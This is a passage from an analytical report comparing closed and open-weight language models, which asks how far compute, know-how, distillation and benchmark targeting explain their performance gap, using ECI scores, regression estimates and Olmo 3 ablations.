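OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023 without describing the architecture or the training method. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 70 times as much as GPT-3's. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, 16 months later. It scored 129.1 on the ECI, compared with 126.0 for the original GPT-4. On the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML, too, it took Meta more than a year to replicate GPT-4's ability, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

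Closed rivals were not much faster than open developers at catching up with GPT-4. Anthropic was the first to overtake it on the ECI, with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. If Anthropic had plenty of compute throughout, about 70% of the open delay would not have been caused by waiting for chips.

That condition probably does not hold. Epoch AI estimates, very tentatively, that Anthropic trained its previous model, Claude 2, with 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute, so part of Anthropic's delay was probably a wait for more chips. Google is a better comparison, because it used an estimated 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, more than twice GPT-4's compute, and still was not the first to overtake GPT-4. This suggests that a lack of know-how held Google back, unless its model had too few published test results to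 rank.

Whether the delay looks like a lack of compute or a lack of knowledge also depends on which open model caught up first. Meta matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, using 1.8 times as much compute. Eight weeks later, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that scored 129.4 on the ECI. Alibaba had used 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little over a third of GPT-4's compute and a fifth of Llama's. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the two companies seem to have reached the same level at almost the same time, Meta with more chips and Alibaba with a more efficient method (or with help from other models' outputs). If Meta's cluster had arrived three months later, Alibaba's model would have ended the delay, which would then have looked like a delay in discovery even though open developers would have known exactly as much.

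GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Counting from that date adds about 7 months to the delays of both closed and open followers. The difference between the delays stays the same, but the part they share grows to about 19 months out of 23 or 24. During the 7 months before release, OpenAI was ahead and its rivals had no public model to imitate.

### o1-preview and a method that needed little extra compute

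With o1-preview, the order of the followers reversed. DeepSeek's R1 came 4.3 months later, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, came after 5.4 months. Anthropic had used about nine times as much training compute as DeepSeek. xAI used about a hundred times as much as DeepSeek for Grok 3, announced in February 2025, but the model scored slightly lower than R1 on the ECI (139.2 against 139.9).

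DeepSeek could move quickly because it built R1 on V3, an ordinary language model it had released in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that R1 took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, including V3's training. Teaching the model to reason therefore added only about 6% to the compute, while the ECI score rose by almost 7 points. A company with enough chips to train V3 did not have to wait for more to make R1.

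With compute set aside, discovery probably took some companies less than the whole 4.3 months. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If it is true, discovery took less than a tenth of Anthropic's 5.4-month delay, and the rest went on training, product work and the decision to release.

Anthropic may also have been in no hurry. Cloutier and colleagues observe that the company never competed for the top of the reasoning benchmarks and concentrated on making Claude the default coding agent. Google had plenty of compute and was trying to catch up, but it took about as long as DeepSeek to match o1-preview. It announced its first reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, on 19 December 2024. The version it released in January, one day after R1, scored 136.4 on the ECI, just above o1-preview's 136.0.

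In another respect, 4.3 months is too short, because the search for the method began before o1-preview. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Gopher's 7 months is too short for the same reason. DeepMind started scaling up its language models soon after October 2019, more than half a year before OpenAI published GPT-3, and the publication only added to DeepMind's motivation.

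### What followers learn from the announcement alone

All of these followers knew that the result was possible, because OpenAI had shown it. A company gives away this knowledge when it announces a model, even if it says nothing about the training. Ho compares the effect to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, others put great effort into doing the same.

Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling, another developer would have needed six more months to discover either the model's capabilities or the regularities behind them, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most accelerated imitation, ahead of donated compute and free training software. Lags measured from an announcement therefore underestimate how long a developer could stay ahead by keeping a result secret.

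DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, with only a rough outline of how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that outline to build a similar system, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the general type of architecture but not its exact layout, the error measures that guided the training or DeepMind's other training innovations, because DeepMind did not publish its paper until the day theirs came out.

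Training RoseTTAFold took four weeks on 64 graphics processors, about half of AlphaFold 2's estimated compute, so waiting for chips can't explain much of the seven-month delay. Perhaps six of those months went into discovery and engineering. On a standard measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, by Epoch AI's reading of a chart. RoseTTAFold's smaller compute may explain some of this difference, but Ho guesses that DeepMind's method was also more efficient. Six months was therefore enough to recover most of an undisclosed method but not all of it, at least in a field where a single training run took little compute.

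### Can copying make up for a tenfold compute gap?

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho asks whether knowledge spillovers, meaning know-how that passes from leading companies to their rivals, could offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. He concludes that they probably could not, for several reasons:

- A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model. If that takes three months, the leader has three months to get further ahead.
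- MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Copying has evidently not spared them the cost of finding out what works.
- Knowledge flows in both directions. Leading companies read the academic literature and open developers' papers, and they hire researchers from poorer rivals and universities.
- Economists have found that when other firms in similar technologies raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's own market value rises by 2 to 3%. Ho admits that this is not directly comparable, but he thinks it too small an effect to suggest that spillovers could offset a tenfold gap.

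For pure copying, the conclusion follows from the accounting identity, because the leader keeps its tenfold advantage even when the know-how ratio K falls to 1. Ho's evidence is more useful for judging how close to 1 copying can bring K. Ho's best evidence is the spending on experiments, although companies also run experiments to invent their own methods. The argument about two-way flows is weaker, because a leader usually has less to learn from those behind it.

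DeepSeek's R1 is a doubtful counterexample. It scored 4 points higher than o1-preview on the ECI, and Ho's colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about a tenth of o1's training compute. But this doesn't show that copying alone made up the tenfold gap. Their guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. DeepSeek released V3 seven months later, and training methods had improved in the meantime. DeepSeek also had its own inventions, including a more efficient way for the network to handle long texts and a simpler reinforcement-learning procedure, and it may have trained on OpenAI's outputs. Still, Ho allows that a breakthrough like reasoning models might be an exception.

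Later releases fit his argument better. When DeepSeek released R1, it was 3 points behind the full version of o1, the best closed model on the ECI. The improved R1, released in May 2025, was 5 points behind o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The change is within the uncertainty of the scores, but it agrees with the growing lag since R1 in *How far behind are open models?* Once both sides knew how to train reasoning models, the companies with more compute could take the method further.

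Ho's point about training time also gives a rough limit on how much of today's gap can come from slow discovery. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A three-month training run therefore puts a follower 3.5 points behind, even if it has the leader's full method and enough chips on release day. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, so training time alone could account for almost half of it. The share is smaller when a follower can build on a model it has already trained, as DeepSeek did with V3.

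## Do closed models do better at equal training compute?

Nobody has shown that closed models do better at equal training compute. In the largest statistical study, OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of small developers, but the margin of error includes no advantage. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is only 1.5 times Alibaba's. In 2025, open-weight models matched some closed models using at most an eighth of the training compute. Both results depend on outsiders' guesses about how much compute closed developers use.

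Comparing models at equal training compute removes the effect of waiting for chips, which makes delays hard to interpret. This leaves the capability residual, K/D, where K is the know-how ratio and D is the open developer's gain from other models' outputs.

### A regression on 809 models

Few models have exactly the same training compute, so Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated the residual by regression. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. After correcting each score y for lucky guesses, they fitted the equation

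ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(c) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left side is the score in log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1 for 73%. Training compute c is 6 × parameters × training tokens, a standard approximation. The period effect is the same for all developers and represents progress shared by the whole field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, is the same for all of a company's models. The remainder is specific to each model.

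The estimated slope β is 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any effect by this slope shows how much extra compute would have raised the score equally:

M = 10^(effect / β)

The shared-progress effect between the first and last periods is 0.692. Since 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877 and 10^0.877 = 7.5, a developer in late 2022 or 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute to match the score of a similar developer in late 2024 or early 2025.

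Mertens and colleagues also divided up the variation in scores by adding compute, period and developer to the equation in every possible order and averaging how much each improved the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation. Developer effects explain between 14% and 34%, depending on which models are in the sample, and the remainder accounts for between 32% and 47%. Models from the same company can therefore differ greatly. To measure this, they compared the efficiency of models from the ten main developers with each company's own average, after adjusting for compute and date. A model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

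These percentages mostly describe small open models. About 770 of the entries are versions of 211 base models that other people fine-tuned and uploaded to a public leaderboard. A large developer effect in this sample shows that companies differ in efficiency, but not that closed companies are ahead.

### Does compute explain 80 to 90% of frontier performance?

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from the researchers' own institute, attributes that share to "scale alone". This might suggest that chips are almost all that open developers lack.

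The figure comes from comparing the best model in the study's first period, Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's account, more compute added 2.9, which is more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3. (The contributions do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

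But OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months before Llama 2 70B came out, and GPT-4 scores 13 points higher on the ECI. In the study, frontier compute grows by a factor of almost 5,000, while by Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4.5 used only 18 times as much compute as GPT-4. Compute is bound to explain a larger share of the improvement when it increases by so much more.

More importantly, two developers working at the same time differ in compute by far less than a factor of 5,000. A know-how ratio of 5 is small compared with 5,000, but it would account for slightly more than half of a twentyfold difference in effective compute (0.7 out of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The 80 to 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of today's gap comes from know-how.

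### The closed developers' margin of error

The developer effects are more relevant. The coefficients and standard errors below come from the study's main regression. The factors are the coefficients converted with the conversion formula, and the 95% ranges are the coefficients plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, converted the same way.

| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Efficiency relative to small developers | 95% range |
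|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.805 (0.692) | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 (0.663) | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| xAI | 0.890 (0.745) | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| Google | 0.627 (0.198) | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 (0.198) | 7 | 2 to 22 |
| Meta | 0.535 (0.278) | 5 | 1 to 23 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 (0.224) | 2 | 0.6 to 8 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 (0.086) | about 60 | 37 to 99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 (0.070) | about 60 | 41 to 92 |

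For OpenAI, 0.805 / 0.789 = 1.02, which gives an estimate of about 10 times the efficiency of small developers. The range runs from five times less efficient to 550 times more. Anthropic's and xAI's ranges are just as uninformative, so the regression cannot distinguish any of these three closed developers from a small one.

Their ranges are so wide largely because their models use far more compute than small developers' models. To estimate what a small developer would have scored with OpenAI's compute, the regression has to extend its slope across that gap, so a slightly different slope changes the estimate a great deal. The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because the study clusters its standard errors by developer, which in a regression with developer effects leaves out most of the scatter among a company's own models.

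Small developers are also the wrong comparison for a study of the gap between closed and open-weight models. Subtracting one developer's effect from another's before converting gives OpenAI's efficiency relative to its main open-weight rivals:

| OpenAI relative to | All 809 models | Larger half of the main developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1.5 | 24 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 31 |
| DeepSeek | 4.6 | 4.2 |
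| Microsoft | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The second column comes from a separate regression on 61 large models. Its slope is flatter, at 0.467, so the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in compute. OpenAI's lead over Alibaba grows from 1.5-fold to 24-fold, and Microsoft goes from well ahead of OpenAI to well behind it. Even the 24-fold lead is statistically weak, because the underlying difference of 0.646 is less than twice OpenAI's standard error. The large-model column is more relevant to the question, and it suggests that closed developers may have a substantial advantage at high compute. We can't determine the size of that advantage from these results, because the estimate changes sixteenfold with the choice of sample.

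### Why Microsoft and Nvidia come out on top

The two most efficient developers in the main regression both released their models' weights, so their lead cannot reflect an advantage of closed models. It may not reflect better training methods either, because Mertens and colleagues list "teacher models" among the things a developer effect can contain and do not separate out their contribution.

The compute figure for Nvidia's Minitron 4B evidently leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it was made from. At 10^21.4 FLOP, it is the lowest figure for any model from the ten main developers that reached a score of 15%. By the 6 × parameters × tokens formula, that much compute would train a four-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, which is very few for a model trained from scratch. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down its own 15-billion-parameter model and retraining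 what was left on the larger model's outputs.

Microsoft has described the earlier models in its Phi series as largely distilled from OpenAI's GPT-4. Phi-4, released in December 2024, scores 131.2 on the ECI, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scores 115.5 with slightly more training compute. This difference of almost 16 points between two open-weight models is larger than any difference between the closed and open-weight models compared below. Training on other models' outputs can evidently produce a large residual without a comparable advance in know-how.

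### Practising for the test

Benchmark targeting, or training models for known kinds of test, can also produce a residual. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 open base models (those without post-training) from before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

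The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both differences shrank to half a point and were no longer statistically significant. The older models gained much more from the practice, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

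A second experiment supports this explanation. On two other tests, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions were in multiple-choice format. They had become better at answering multiple-choice questions without becoming more knowledgeable. In a comparison between developers, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2 at equal compute, but fine-tuning both on the same material removed its lead.

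Since MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, part of any developer effect in the regression may come from practice of this kind. Such practice is know-how in a sense, but it is easy and well known. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' correction requires fine-tuning every model in the comparison. Outsiders can't do that freely with a closed model, so they can't tell how much of a closed developer's residual would remain after the correction.

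Other choices that affect the residual are public too. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded the architecture and data mixture of 92 open base models and tried to predict their results on 12 benchmarks. Adding these details to model size and number of training tokens improved the predictions on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. They also found that a data mixture with 15 to 25% code gave the best balance between language and programming tasks. A developer can therefore do better than its compute predicts by making choices that anyone could copy.

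Relying on a single benchmark is also risky. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) compares Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with the best of three closed models. The closed lead is 5 points on MMLU-Pro but 13 points on NaturalReasoning, another set of reasoning questions. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on difficult mathematics problems, shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold and the spread between models rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. If closed developers' know-how shows mainly in harder reasoning, MMLU-Pro will underestimate it.

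### How much compute did closed models use?

Closed developers rarely publish parameter counts or numbers of training tokens. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models generally disclose too little for reliable comparisons between models. For the missing figures, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.AI, the only source they knew of for large closed models. The site supplied the compute for 16 of the 809 models, and the regression's results for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI depend entirely on those estimates.

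The compute estimates may be far off. The study puts GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's figure of 3.8 × 10²⁶. If Epoch AI is right, GPT-4.5 is ten times as efficient as the study assumes. If the study overestimated the compute for all of OpenAI's models tenfold, OpenAI's factor would be about 100 instead of 10.

The same problem affects DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model whose compute is well documented. The study puts its training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴. The study's formula probably counts all 671 billion parameters, although DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. This would inflate the compute about eighteenfold. DeepSeek's true efficiency is therefore likely to be well above the estimated 2.3 times that of small developers. The study seems to overestimate both closed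 compute, which makes the knowledge gap look too small, and open compute, which makes it look too large.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models to check that the guesses had not driven their results, and found that compute still contributed most to progress at the frontier. Without GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period is DeepSeek-V3, so the check depends on its inflated compute figure. The score rose by 1.8 in log-odds between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, and they attribute 1.5 of that to compute. On Epoch AI's figures, compute rose only fourfold between the two models. At the same slope, a fourfold increase accounts for about 0.5, or roughly a quarter of the rise.

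The main result holds up better, since compute still explains about 2.1 of the 2.5 rise with Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-4.5. Whether compute or better methods drove progress therefore depends on whether one looks at OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, or DeepSeek, which had few.

### Pairs of similar models

Comparing individual pairs avoids fitting one slope to models of very different sizes. One can match two models on compute and compare their scores, or match them on score and compare their compute. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and ECI scores, with intervals in brackets.

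| Closed model | Open-weight model | Compute ratio (closed / open) | ECI, closed | ECI, open | Implied K/D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 0.7 | 130.0 (128–136) | 129.1 (126–134) | 1.8 |
| Grok-2 (December 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 0.8 | 130.8 (128–135) | 129.1 (126–134) | 1.9 |
| Grok-2 (December 2024) | Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | 3.8 | 130.8 (128–135) | 129.4 (125–133) | 0.4 |
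| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8 | 142.0 (140–148) | 142.2 (139–148) | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 115 | 137.7 (135–143) | 137.2 (135–143) | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 ECI points. Model families that one company trained in similar ways give a rough check on this number. Between the smallest and largest models in each family, Meta's scores rise by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first LLaMA series, 15 for Llama 2, 6.5 for Llama 3 and 9 for Llama 3.1. The number chosen matters little in the table because the paired scores are so close.

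The closed developers look almost twice as efficient as Meta but less efficient than Alibaba and DeepSeek, in the most extreme case by a factor of about 100. The most efficient open developer is the relevant comparison for the knowledge gap, since it shows the best that know-how outside the closed companies can do.

This doesn't show that DeepSeek knew a hundred times as much as OpenAI. Choosing pairs with equal scores and very different compute selects unusually efficient open models and unusually inefficient closed ones, and GPT-4.5 was inefficient even for OpenAI. DeepSeek released its R1 update three months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and methods improved during that time. DeepSeek may also have trained on closed models' outputs, which would lower K/D without lowering K. A company with plenty of chips also has less reason to use them efficiently.

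Most of the compute estimates for these closed models are uncertain. Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet "speculative" and those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 "likely", and is confident only about Grok-2. If Anthropic had used a third of the estimated compute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio of 8 would fall below 3. Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for many newer closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so this method cannot show whether closed developers have since become more efficient.

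### OpenAI's methods in an open-weight model

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. It was trained with a closed laboratory's methods, and its training compute is known fairly well, at 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Comparing it with models trained on open recipes therefore doesn't require guessing how much compute a closed model used.

Alibaba released a new version of Qwen3-235B, trained with an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven days before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Alibaba's model scores 145.8 on the ECI (interval 142 to 153), and OpenAI's scores 140.8 (135 to 148). At face value, OpenAI's model is about three times less efficient, or two to six times less using the slopes from Meta's model families. But the intervals overlap widely, and the April 2025 version of Alibaba's model, for which Epoch AI lists the same training compute, scores 139.7,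 slightly below gpt-oss-120b.

Other open-weight models from 2025 trained with 4 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP score between 130.6, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and 146.5, for DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out in December. OpenAI is well within this range. Google, another closed developer that publishes some smaller models, did no better with its Gemma series. Gemma 2 27B, released in June 2024, scores 122.5, while DeepSeek-V2, released a month earlier and trained with half the compute, scores 124.4.

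If closed laboratories had used methods worth a factor of ten in compute to train these models, the models should have scored about 10 points above the best open-weight models of similar compute, and none did. But a company that sells access to its best models has good reason to keep its best methods out of a model it gives away, since competitors can study the weights and train on the outputs. OpenAI may also have designed gpt-oss-120b to run cheaply rather than to score as high as possible. Its score is therefore a minimum for what OpenAI could achieve with that much compute in mid-2025, and it is no higher than what Chinese developers achieved at the time.

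### What the compute figures leave out

Alibaba's two versions of Qwen3-235B are 6 ECI points apart, and the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 are 4 points apart. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both versions of each model. The improvements must have come largely from post-training, whose compute is small or unrecorded. A 5-point residual between two companies is therefore no larger than the difference one company can make by revising its own model.

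Mertens and colleagues have a similar problem. They add fine-tuning tokens where developers report them, but most developers do not. They also exclude ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lack data on how much compute these models use while answering. With these models included, progress at the frontier depends less on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The exclusion is defensible, but it removes the period's clearest case of a closed laboratory discovering a valuable method first. The data end in March 2025, and nearly all leading models since then have been reasoning models.

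Comparing scores at equal training compute can also miss differences in how much compute models use to answer. *OckBench* (2025), which measures how many tokens models need to solve problems, reports 82.5% accuracy for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 83,600 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reaches 82.0% with 3,200, or 26 times fewer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because its model ran at its highest effort setting while GPT-5.4 ran at medium. Still, an index that records only accuracy treats the two as equal, so it would miss any know-how closed developers have for training models to reason more concisely.

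Training compute also excludes experiments, although a company that can afford more of them will get more out of its final run. That gain is know-how, so it belongs in the residual, but the residual doesn't show how much of the know-how came from using extra compute for experiments.

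## How much of frontier performance do fully public recipes explain?

Olmo 3, the best-documented public recipe of late 2025, at best matched closed models from about a year earlier. It used roughly a twentieth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Nobody has trained a model with a fully public recipe and as much compute as closed developers now use, so we don't know how much of their lead would remain if someone did. The rest of the evidence comes from ablations on very small models, which show how much individual public ideas help.

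### Turning an ablation into a compute factor

A researcher who keeps training compute fixed in an ablation can convert the change in score into a compute-efficiency factor. In pre-training, the usual score is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. It falls with compute C in a regular way:

L − L₀ = a × C^(−α)

Here a and α are fitted constants, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. If a new component multiplies L − L₀ by r at the same compute, the old recipe needs this many times more compute to keep up:

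M = (1/r)^(1/α)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a scaling exponent of α = 0.093 for small Transformers. At that value, a component that lowers the avoidable loss by 2% is equivalent to using 24% more compute, and one that lowers it by 10% is equivalent to using 3.1 times as much. A small error in the loss therefore causes a large error in the estimated compute factor.

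In their own ablations they fixed the loss instead and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach it. For a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they found these compute-efficiency factors:

| Newer component | Older component | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each block (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method for updating the weights | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
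| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Best learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

### Why the factors do not multiply

It is tempting to multiply such factors to get the value of a whole recipe. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a new recipe contains two new components, X and Y, and that reaching a target score takes the following compute:

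| Recipe | Compute needed |
|---|---|
| With X and Y | 100 |
| With Y only | 180 |
| With X only | 150 |
| With neither | 130 |

Removing X from the new recipe suggests that X improves efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and removing Y suggests a factor of 1.5. The product is 2.7, but the new recipe is only 1.3 times as efficient as the old one, because each component works badly without the other. Adding X alone to the old recipe would even make X look harmful.

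Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they put four older components back into a modern Transformer. The losses from putting them back one at a time multiply to a factor of 3.55, but putting back all four together gave a factor of 1.33. They compare the single ablations to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55.

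Interactions also occur in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved Olmo 3 more when it followed training on pairs of better and worse answers than when it came directly after imitation training. The effect measured by ablating reinforcement learning alone would therefore depend on the training that came before it.

### What each stage of Olmo 3 adds

Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, with the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. They also published the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which they had selected the pre-training data. The larger model saw about 5.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula its training compute was

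6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a third of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3. The scores after each stage, in per cent, show where the gains came from:

| Olmo 3 model | Mathematics | Code | MMLU (academic knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B after pre-training | 23.5 | 19.8 | 62.3 |
| 7B after mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 66.9 |
| 32B after pre-training | 48.4 | 29.8 | 71.7 |
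| 32B after mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| 32B after long-context training | 61.4 | 39.7 | 76.2 |

Mid-training used only about 3% of the larger model's tokens but raised its mathematics score by 21 points. The smaller model with mid-training beat the larger one without it in both mathematics and code, using a quarter of the compute. Mid-training was therefore equivalent to more than a fourfold increase in compute for those skills, but to less than that for academic knowledge, where the smaller model still trailed.

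Some of the gain in mathematics comes from training on problems like those in the test. The mid-training data includes 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 training problems of MATH, one of the tests in the mathematics score. Ettinger and colleagues removed copies of test questions, but similar problems remained. The learning rate also falls to zero during mid-training, which tends to raise scores regardless of the data.

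They ran many small ablations to choose the data. In each one, they continued training a model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate source mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and compared it with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web text instead. They did 80 such runs on 25 sources for mathematics alone. The value of a source depended on how much of it they used. One collection of rewritten Python code raised the score on a programming test by 5 points with 5 billion tokens and by 13.5 points with 12.5 billion.

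Improving one skill could also weaken another. A mixture weighted towards mathematics, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher than the final mixture in mathematics, but almost 8 points lower on questions outside science and technology. Anyone who scored the ablation only on mathematics would have chosen the wrong mixture for a general-purpose model.

The largest change came from teaching the model to reason. The previous generation's 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2, solved 0.9% of the problems in AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition. Olmo 3.1 Think, the updated reasoning model released in December 2025, solved 78.1%, although its base model was trained on fewer tokens. The update included 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 processors, or about 8% of the original project's processor time. According to Data Phoenix's *Ai2's OLMo 3.1*, this added more than 5 points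 on AIME and more than 20 on IFBench, a test of following instructions. Public know-how therefore improved greatly within a year at roughly constant pre-training compute, helped by training on other models' outputs.

### How far behind was Olmo 3?

Whether fully public recipes match open-weight models of the same size depends on which tests are counted. Averaged over the 16 tests for which both have results, Olmo 3.1 Think scored 75.9% and Qwen 3 32B, which Alibaba had released in April 2025, scored 75.1%. Without IFBench, which Olmo's developer Ai2 created, Olmo trails by about a point. The fully open model was therefore level with, or slightly behind, an open-weight model more than seven months older. In *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, Lambert (2025), a core contributor to Olmo 3, wrote that fully open models must be more than replications of models from 6 to 12 months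 earlier, and this gap falls within that range.

The base models, before post-training, were further apart. Ettinger and colleagues kept four tests aside and did not run them until after the release. The table compares Olmo 3 with Qwen 2.5 32B, from September 2024, on three of these and on the tests that guided development:

| Skill | Development tests: Olmo / Qwen | Tests kept aside: Olmo / Qwen |
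|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 61.9 / 64.7 | 29.6 / 40.7 |
| Code | 39.7 / 48.3 | 21.8 / 40.3 |
| Science and general knowledge | 74.5 / 82.2 | 49.7 / 61.1 |

Olmo's deficit is larger on every held-out test, as one would expect if the team had tuned the recipe to its development tests. One of the held-out tests is MMLU-Pro, so we can use the slope that Mertens and colleagues estimated for it to convert Qwen's lead into compute. After we correct for lucky guesses, the lead corresponds to 4.4 times the compute. Alibaba probably used about three times as much compute as Olmo's team, if it trained this model on as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version. That leaves a factor of 1.4 for the advantage of Alibaba's undisclosed recipe over Olmo's public one, which was published 14 months later.

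There are few direct comparisons with closed models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, claims competitive results against GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which were cheaper OpenAI models rather than its best. For Olmo 3, ECI scores give an indirect minimum for the lag behind closed models. The April 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 139.7. If Qwen 3 32B was no better than that, and Olmo 3 was about level with Qwen 3 32B, then Olmo 3 was below OpenAI's o1, which scored about 143 and came out in December 2024. The lag would then be at least 11 months.

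On the same assumptions, Olmo 3 was at least 14 points behind Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two days earlier. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points, the overall ratio G was at least about 25. Google has not disclosed Gemini's training compute. If it was the same as GPT-4's, compute accounts for a factor of 19, leaving a factor of only 1.3 from the minimum for G. If it matched Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, compute accounts for a factor of about 350, far more than that minimum. Olmo does trail the closed frontier, but we can't infer much about know-how from the gap without knowing Gemini's training compute.

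Later fully open models have not shown how much of frontier performance public recipes explain. Ai2's news from April to November 2026 includes no new flagship Olmo, though in October the institute released software for training much larger models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that uses 2.8 billion parameters per token and matches or beats others of similar active size, but this is again a comparison among small models.

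### Is better data worth more than better design?

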